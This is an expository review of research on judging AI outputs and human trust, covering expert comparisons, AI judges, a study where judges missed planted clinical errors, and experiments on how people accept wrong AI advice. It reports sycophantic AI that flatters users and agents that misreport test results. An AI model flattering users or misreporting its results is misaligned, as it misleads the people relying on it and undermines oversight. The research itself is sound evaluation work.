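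*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied people who asked AI for advice about personal conflicts. Participants rated answers that took their side as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who judged the models only by user satisfaction would have chosen the more flattering one.

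Training on approval works when people can recognise a better answer, as they can for much of what they ask for. It is riskiest when a wrong answer can look as good as a right one and the evaluator has no time or means to check.

### Blind comparison by experts

Experts are better able than casual users to notice errors. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, used experts to judge work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal memo or preparing a financial spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other professionals in the same field compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

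Each comparison took over an hour on average, so it got far more attention than a leaderboard vote does. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The top figure had risen to about 74% in a *GDPval* poster for a 2026 machine learning conference. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra do not include GDPval.

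An 84.9% rate of wins and ties doesn't mean that 84.9% of the work was correct, since an expert may prefer the better of two flawed documents. Counting ties with wins also raises the model's score. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45% scores 55%, although it loses more often than it wins. The poster's description of 50% as a "parity line" is therefore generous.

The score also treats all losses alike. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ratings, about 3% of the total, were for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second expert thought the AI's work was better.

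A single preference can also combine qualities that a buyer would want to judge separately. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and following instructions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rates analysis and presentation separately on its own test of office work. GPT-6 Astra rated higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on analysis but lower on presentation. A user who needs sound figures and will redo the slides anyway would be better served by Astra, regardless of the combined rating.

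Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time such work saves once an expert has to review it. In their simplest case, the expert tries the model once and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human's time

The tasks took people 404 minutes on average, and a review took 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person, but with a win rate of 39% it made the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, made it slower, at 0.87 times the speed of an unaided expert. The estimate doesn't account for the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses. On the other hand, it assumes that an expert who rejects the output can salvage nothing from it.

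GDPval's tasks are also clearer than much real work because each prompt specifies exactly what the expert wants. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The choice of tasks also matters. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that a benchmark should cover the fields where advanced AI is most valuable, such as chip design and biology, rather than represent the whole economy. The best model scored 12% on their benchmark when they released it in November. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to treat GDPval's high figures as a measure of professional work in general.

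### Agreement beyond chance

Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of GDPval comparisons. To interpret a figure like that, one needs to know how often they would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, makes this correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

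Suppose two lawyers review the same 100 AI-written letters and each approves 80. They both approve 70 and both reject 10, so they agree on 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both approve 64% of the letters (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each lawyer had approved half the letters and they still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

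GDPval's 71% agreement between experts would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 if there were no ties and the experts chose the AI's work half the time. This is a rough illustration, because experts could call a tie and models differ in how often they win. Still, it suggests that two professionals often disagree about which piece of work is better, so one expert's verdict on one document is weak evidence. Averages over hundreds of comparisons can still be fairly stable.

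High agreement among raters doesn't prove that they are right. Two lawyers can both approve a paragraph because it is well written, even though it cites a case that doesn't exist.

### AI judges

Expert comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of other systems. They usually validate the judge by checking how often it agrees with people. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

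Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* reports closer agreement on questions about law and finance. Its judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. The judge has a narrower task than choosing the better of two whole documents. It checks an answer against 10 to 30 criteria that professionals wrote for that question.

An AI judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other may still be a worse measure of quality than the experts. If experts disagree because each makes different small mistakes, those mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons. If an AI judge always rates the longer document higher, its mistakes do not cancel out, and a developer who uses its ratings to train a model will get longer documents.

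Other biases include position bias, where a judge favours the answer shown first (or second), and self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tended to rate their own text above other text that people considered equally good. Researchers can reduce position bias by showing the answers in both orders. Self-preference is harder to remove, though using a judge from a different company may help.

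Checking AI judges only against each other is an even weaker test. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an AI judge in place of experts on GDPval tasks and balanced the order of the documents. Three judge models agreed with each other on 72.3% to 77.2% of cases. This is slightly above the 71% agreement between experts on GDPval, but it doesn't show that any of the models agreed with the experts.

### A test with planted clinical errors

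Giving a judge errors whose location is already known can show what it misses. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) did this in November with AI agents that work in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty runs by copying 193 correct ones and planting a single error in each copy. In some, the agent ordered ten times the right dose, and in others it acted on the wrong patient or skipped a required laboratory test.

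Six openly available models then judged the correct and faulty runs. Ghafouri measured how well each model told the two apart by taking the share of faulty runs it flagged and subtracting the share of correct runs it flagged. A model that flags every run therefore scores zero, even though it catches every error.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. With the full record of the run, their average score rose to 0.75. Seeing the patient data that the agent had received, as well as its actions, raised judges' scores by 0.39 over seeing the actions alone. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve scores overall and made it harder for judges to notice misreported test results.

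Misreported results were the hardest errors for the judges to catch. In a sample of 40 runs that judges had passed as safe, nine of the explanations stated that the reported value contradicted the record. Despite its medical training, MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% of runs did, 63% of its warnings would be correct.

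The best single judge had a discrimination score of 0.81, and combining all six raised it only to about 0.85. On average, each judge caught 84% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, a majority of at least four would have caught about 94%. A majority caught only 87%, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. Voting can even catch fewer errors than a single judge does on average when most judges are wrong. Individual judges caught an average of 49% of misreported results, but a majority caught only 35%.

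Adding a different kind of check helped more. A rule-based program caught only 71% of the errors and missed every wrong medical code, but it caught all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test, which the benchmark's original grader had accepted. Together, the program and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the errors.

The 97% probably overstates how well the combination would work in practice. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if the same program had already passed it, so the program could not raise a false alarm on those runs. The errors were also planted one at a time in short tasks, and larger commercial models might judge better.

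### When judgement is the right measure

If the aim is to please the person judging, that person's preference is the ground truth. Someone who asks for a birthday toast, for example, is right about which version they prefer. The question still has to match the aim. A user may like an answer at first and regret following it a week later, so a company that cares about lasting satisfaction should ask again after the user has acted on the advice.

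Judgement is also the better measure when experts agree about quality but cannot state a rule for it. Two law partners may agree on which of two memos to send to a client, while any formula based on length or the number of cases cited would often rank the other higher. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code for METR made this kind of judgement.

The firm can find out whether its partners share a standard by having them rate the same memos independently, without knowing who wrote them, and measuring their agreement with kappa. If agreement is low, the partners may be weighing different things, and having them rate clarity and legal argument separately might show this. If they still disagree, their average ratings will show little more than which memos were popular in that office. Someone also has to look up the citations, because ratings of the writing don't establish whether they are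 correct.

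## Calibrated trust and how it is measured

Few users can check every output or test a system properly, so most rely on how much they trust it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of when that trust is appropriate. Many researchers have built on three properties that Lee and See described in 2004: calibration, resolution and specificity.

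### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A lawyer who expects an AI tool to get nine citations in ten right is well calibrated if it does. If the tool gets only six in ten right, the lawyer trusts it too much. (A system's own stated confidence can also be calibrated, but here the expectation belongs to the user.)

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a firm has three tools that get 60%, 80% and 95% of citations right, and a lawyer expects each to get about 78% right. That is correct on average, but the lawyer's trust has no resolution, so it doesn't help the lawyer choose a tool or decide which tool's citations to look up.

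Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular function or situation. A lawyer might trust a tool to find cases that exist, trust it less to summarise them, and not trust it at all to predict a ruling. Lee and See also apply the idea to changes over time, so highly specific trust would change after an update that made the tool better or worse.

Legal authorities now expect something similar of lawyers, as Williams (2026) shows in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI. A model rule that the state's judges can adopt requires anyone who uses AI in a filing to understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, which Williams interprets as calibration. The American Bar Association tells lawyers to check outputs in proportion to the tool and the task, which requires specificity. But lawyers have little evidence to calibrate against. Earlier studies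 that Williams cites found that general-purpose language models got 58% to 82% of questions about case law wrong, while commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer systems may do better, but these error rates vary too widely for a lawyer to have calibrated trust in "legal AI" as a whole.

### Warranted trust

Trust can match a system's performance by luck. Suppose two lawyers use a tool that gets 90% of citations right, and both expect it to be right about 90% of the time. One has looked up 100 of its citations, while the other likes the design of its website. Both are calibrated, but if the tool had got only 60% right, the first lawyer would have found about 40 bad citations. The second would still have expected 90%, because the website would have looked the same.

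Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this definition, only the first lawyer's trust is warranted. In another of their examples, a developer with a large budget can afford both an attractive interface and an accurate model, so the two often go together, although neither causes the other. A user who trusts attractive tools may therefore often be right without having warranted trust. Some researchers use "calibrated" and "warranted" as synonyms, which makes cases like this hard to describe.

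The definition suggests a test in which a researcher measures people's trust, changes how well the system performs, and measures their trust again. The researcher could damage the model, improve its predictions or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes with performance, the more of it was warranted. If accuracy fell from 90% to 60% but users' average trust rating fell only from 5.5 to 5.3 out of 7, most of their trust probably came from something other than the system's performance.

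Even sensible users can't adjust their trust to a change in accuracy if they get no feedback and can't check the answers. The researcher also has to keep the style of the outputs the same, or users may react to clumsier wording rather than to the change in accuracy.

Trust requires that users have something to lose, so Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. They looked at seven datasets from a benchmark for research on explaining language models' decisions and thought that only two or three involved both real effort and possible harm.

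Technical knowledge doesn't always prevent unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which data scientists came to trust models without good reason, even though they understood some of the mathematics. In another case they cite, an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

### Why a matching average is not enough

Even warranted and well-calibrated trust may not tell a user which outputs to accept. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right, and two users each accept 80 of them. User A knows how accurate the system is but can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, so A accepts 80 at random. User B can usually tell them apart. On average, the results are:

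| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 of 20 |
| User B | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 of 20 |

Users A and B both accept 80% of the system's outputs, which matches its accuracy. But 95% of the outputs B accepts are right, compared with 80% for A, which is no better than the whole batch. B has much better discrimination, which can't be seen from the acceptance rate or the system's accuracy.

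User A would make 80 right decisions by accepting all 100 outputs, but makes only 68 by choosing at random (64 acceptances and 4 rejections). *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that people who can't tell a system's errors from its successes should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are, and never when it is less accurate. Matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is therefore the wrong aim for A. Calibrated trust can still help A decide whether to use the system at all, and whether 20 errors in 100 would do enough harm to justify checking the outputs.

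### Trust questionnaires

Researchers often measure trust by asking people about it. In a widely used questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), people rate 12 statements about an automated system on a seven-point scale. Some statements describe the system favourably, for example as dependable, and others unfavourably, for example as deceptive.

Later scales are specifically about AI. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". People tended to answer all four similarly, with a high Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency) of 0.89. But consistent answers don't prove that the scale measures how well people expect the system to perform, and the statement about best interests seems to be more about the system's intentions.

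A rating also can't be converted directly into an expected accuracy. Someone who rates a system 5 out of 7 doesn't necessarily expect 71% of its outputs to be right. A single rating therefore can't show whether trust is calibrated, although repeated ratings can show whether it is rising or falling. To test calibration, a researcher could ask how many of the next 100 outputs the person expects to be right, and then count how many are.

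### Agreement and switching

Other measures record what people do. The simplest is the agreement rate, or how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. It can be high even when people ignore the advice. Suppose someone gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right alone, the AI gets 80% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62% of the questions (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) before the person sees any of the AI's answers.

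Researchers can avoid this problem by having people answer before they see the advice. The switching rate is how often people then change their answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a similar measure in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

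If someone first estimates the cost of a repair at £400, sees the AI's estimate of £600 and settles on £500, the weight of advice is 0.5.

None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. Someone who switches only to good advice can have the same switching rate as someone who switches only to bad advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice. Eight measured agreement and eight measured switching, often together. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure can show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

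### Acceptance of right and wrong outputs

A better method is to calculate separate acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. This distinguishes User A, who accepts 80% of both, from User B, who accepts 95% of the right outputs and 20% of the wrong ones. Williams recommends the same approach for legal AI and considers the share of wrong outputs that lawyers catch the more important figure.

When most advice is right, a score that combines the two rates can rise simply because people accept more advice, even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference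 that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently, so they warn against concluding that people had become better at telling the two apart.

Even separate rates don't show what people would have done without the AI. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from the AI might have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues think this difference matters ethically, because it is worse if the AI's advice led the doctor to abandon the right answer.

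### Comparing the final answer with the first

Schemmer and colleagues therefore look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

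They tested these measures in an experiment with 200 people. For each of 16 hotel reviews, participants judged whether it was genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. For about half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict.

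Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the second figure as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But the first figure means that people also kept their first answer about 70% of the time when it was wrong. They were almost equally likely to keep it whether it was right or wrong, which suggests a reluctance to change answers more than an ability to tell right advice from wrong.

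With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 69.5%. People kept their first answer 69% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they may have become slightly better at telling whether it was right. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Final accuracy was only 56%, compared with 54% without highlighting.

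Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only described the features behind the AI's decision. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. A researcher who reported only relative AI reliance would have missed the lower self-reliance.

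Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway. They therefore miss cases where both were wrong and the AI's agreement stopped the person from looking again. Raees and Papangelis describe another approach, by Cabitza and colleagues, that counts every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, but only two of the 22 studies used it.

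Requiring people to answer first is another limitation, because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a report has not usually written a summary already. Answering first may also make people think harder than they normally would.

### Separating poor reliance from poor discrimination

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in the usual definitions of reliance. If a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet in several experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

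A person's reliance level is how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The person can be compared with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, with the AI right on 60 and the person right on 40. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers. If the ideal decision-maker could always tell which of them was right, it would get all 100. The real person follows the AI on 70 questions and gets 70 of the 100 right.

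An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI on exactly 70 questions would get 90 right, because the AI is right on only 60 of the 100. The person's 30 mistakes therefore divide into two parts:

- 10 come from following the AI too often (reliance loss)
- 20 come from following it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss)

Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the most that the person and the AI could gain by working together. Here the maximum gain is 40 answers (100 minus 60), so the losses are 25% and 50%. Persuading this person to trust the AI less would recover at most 10 answers.

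Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not improved the results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. They suggested designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to fail, and putting less effort into adjusting people's overall trust.

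The method can also identify experiments that were unlikely to show any benefit from working with AI. In Lai and Tan's earlier study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could gain little by sometimes overruling it.

The main difficulty is estimating how well an ideal decision-maker could do. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues used one that in effect knew how every case in the data had turned out. No real person could meet this standard, and it may make discrimination loss look larger than it is. However, they report that a more cautious estimate supported their conclusions. The method also requires a record of people's first answers and a known value for each outcome.

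### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

How much people say they trust an AI often differs from how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the scores explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was almost the same with and without highlighting (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), although people with highlighting were more willing to switch to correct advice.

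One reason is that a questionnaire measures trust in the system in general, while each decision is about a particular output. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, someone generally trusts an adviser but decides that one piece of advice is wrong. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, as the research on automation showed.

Raees and Papangelis note that people may also trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. That trust would raise questionnaire scores but not affect switching, because there would be few disagreements in which people could switch.

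Better-informed expectations don't always change behaviour either. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which people were given information about an expert system (an early kind of AI that gave advice in a specialist field). The information made their confidence in the system's reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Researchers who want to know whether users will accept wrong outputs therefore have to observe what users do. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out how people feel about a system.

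### Objections to trust as a target

Some critics doubt that a system has a definite level of capability for trust to match. The same model may be good at summarising contracts and bad at dating them, and its performance can change with the wording of a request or after an update. Lee and See answer that trust can be specific to particular functions and situations. Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that people always trust a system to keep to a particular "contract", meaning a stated behaviour in a given context. They describe a model that does no better than chance overall but is right more often on some types of case than on others. Users who can recognise the types it handles better can have well-founded trust in it on those cases.

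This answers the objection in principle, but users still need evidence about each function. Williams reports that the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that there are no independent benchmarks for legal AI. The state's court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

A second difficulty is that many generative tasks have no single right answer, as Hossain and Nawmi point out about student essays. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what counts as reliance if a user accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse. The problem is especially serious for personal and moral advice, where *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that there may be no objectively correct answer.

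Even in an open-ended text, researchers can score the factual claims as right or wrong. For the rest, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text the user keeps and whether the user achieves the intended result. They propose defining overreliance as relying on the AI and not getting the desired outcome.

Both suggestions have weaknesses. A person may keep most of a draft out of laziness or because the draft was good. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so a person who followed sensible career advice and then lost the job in a recession would count as having over-relied. Under-reliance is also hard to identify, because the researcher would have to know that the rejected advice would have worked.

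In October 2026, Benk and Sokol made a broader objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance, so the hiker's trust could have been perfectly calibrated. But the hiker also needed to consider whether distance was what mattered, and whether to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

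Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, where some are unknown and may be unknowable. They argue that calibration makes sense only in a small world, because it requires a correct answer to compare the AI's output with. It also requires a stable goal, but people often work out what they want as they decide, and the AI may influence this.

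Benk and Sokol separate three levels of decision: which option to choose, how to go about choosing, and what the goals and options are. Following an AI's recommendation is one way of choosing, and measuring trust shows only whether people should follow the AI. An AI system could instead help people define the problem or decide whether to delegate the choice at all. Benk and Sokol think people and AI systems most need to adapt to each other in these decisions, and they call this mutual adaptation "bidirectional alignment".

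One possible response is to use more rigorous measures, such as Guo and colleagues' method. Benk and Sokol point out that this method works only after someone has settled what the options are and how much each outcome is worth. But in many everyday uses of AI, these are settled for at least part of the task. For example, a lawyer may be unsure what a client wants and still need to know whether a cited case exists. Specificity also explains some of what went wrong for the hiker, who made a decision about safety by relying on a tool that compared distances.

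Using AI at the higher levels of a decision doesn't remove the need for trust either. If the tool had helped the hiker list the options, the hiker would have had to trust it not to leave out an important one, and an omission is harder to check than a distance. Benk and Sokol object to using calibration as a general standard for decisions with AI, but they don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that their alternative is hard to apply. Judged by its process, the hiker's decision might count as a success even after a head injury, which most people would find absurd.

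## How often people catch AI errors

In the largest recent experiments, people caught only a minority of an AI system's errors. On the questions the AI got wrong, they did worse with its help than when they worked alone, so they could have avoided some of the errors they accepted.

### The same questions with and without AI help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items with known answers. The items came from eight datasets and resembled tasks involved in overseeing AI. Raters decided, for example, whether an agent's plan was safe, whether a chatbot was being deceptive, or what the right answer to a factual question was. About three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers took their most common answer as the committee's verdict.

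Without AI help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items, while Anthropic's Sonnet model, working alone, was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different items. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items. Sonnet's errors overlapped less with the committees' errors than with those of Google's Gemini, so a committee was a more useful second opinion than another model.

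The 12.7% corresponds to unaided committees correctly answering 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. The committees had not seen Sonnet's answers, so the 36.7% is the share of its errors that people could have corrected, not the share they noticed.

The researchers then tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short argument for each, and the rater chose between them. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares the committees' accuracy with and without help.

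| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where that model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The committees' accuracy rose 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, which added 4.8 points to their overall score. It fell 16.1 points on the 34.7% that Sonnet got wrong, which took away 5.6. The net change was a drop of 0.8 points, so a researcher who measured only overall accuracy would have concluded that the help made almost no difference and missed how much worse the committees did on the model's errors.

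Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception items, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, compared with a third of the time for choosing at random from three candidates. The interface hid Sonnet's ranking and shuffled the order, so the raters were not simply deferring to its first choice. The wrong answer may have convinced them for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first. Gemini's method often left people little to contribute. On questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions.

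The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. On detailed plans that were unsafe, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, which suggests that raters with help were more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

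Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes. They recruited people for the conditions in separate rounds, and their records don't show random assignment. For one dataset, only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements. "Where the model was wrong" also refers to the model's answer when it worked alone, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping. On one dataset, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided responses because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the responses given with Gemini's help. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's method on that dataset.

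They also tried leaving people's judgements unchanged and using a rule to choose between the person's answer and the model's for each item. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even the best rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points lower than always using whichever source was better overall. The rules didn't help because neither source's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for how far the committee members agreed.

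### Reasoning questions with faulty advice

Shi and colleagues used errors that the models happened to make. Other researchers plant errors, which lets them give people right and wrong advice on the same question. Shaw and Nave did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20, and the correct answer is 5 cents.

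In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions of this kind. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot would give the right answer or the obvious but wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling the two apart. Accuracy was 45.8% for people working alone, 71.0% on questions where the chatbot was set to be right, and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. These figures include questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot, so weaker reasoners asking for help more often can't explain the differences.

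Some of those who accepted a wrong answer would have given it anyway, because the chatbot made mistakes people tend to make on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better estimate of the harm than the 79.8% figure. But these mistakes were unusually easy to check. For example, anyone who doubted the 10-cent answer could have added up the prices in a few seconds.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Each standard deviation of higher trust in AI, as measured by a short questionnaire, was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow wrong answers.

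Shaw and Nave report that faulty advice lowered accuracy in two further experiments, one that added time pressure and another that added payment for right answers and feedback after each question.

### Questions people could decline to answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave any of them unanswered. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

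In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The live model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies. The difference was larger this time, 44% compared with 3%.

In the second experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so on average their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10% right.

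Later experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding. They should therefore have answered only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. The shares of questions that people got right, withheld and got wrong were:

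| | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

When payment was at stake, people without AI lost an average of about half a cent per question, and people with AI lost about 6 cents. Payment made people with AI more careful. They consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and gave more right answers. Payment raised withholding by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect. AI had a much larger effect on withholding than payment did.

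In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. Without payment, people withheld 1% of answers when they saw the advice and 35% when they didn't. They got 7% right with the advice and 27% without it, so the advice must have replaced some right answers people would otherwise have given.

### What deliberately faulty advice can show

If a system is usually right, following its advice is sensible, so a high acceptance rate shows little about whether people are paying attention. Researchers can measure how wrong advice affects people's decisions if they know which advice is wrong and have a comparison group who answered without it.

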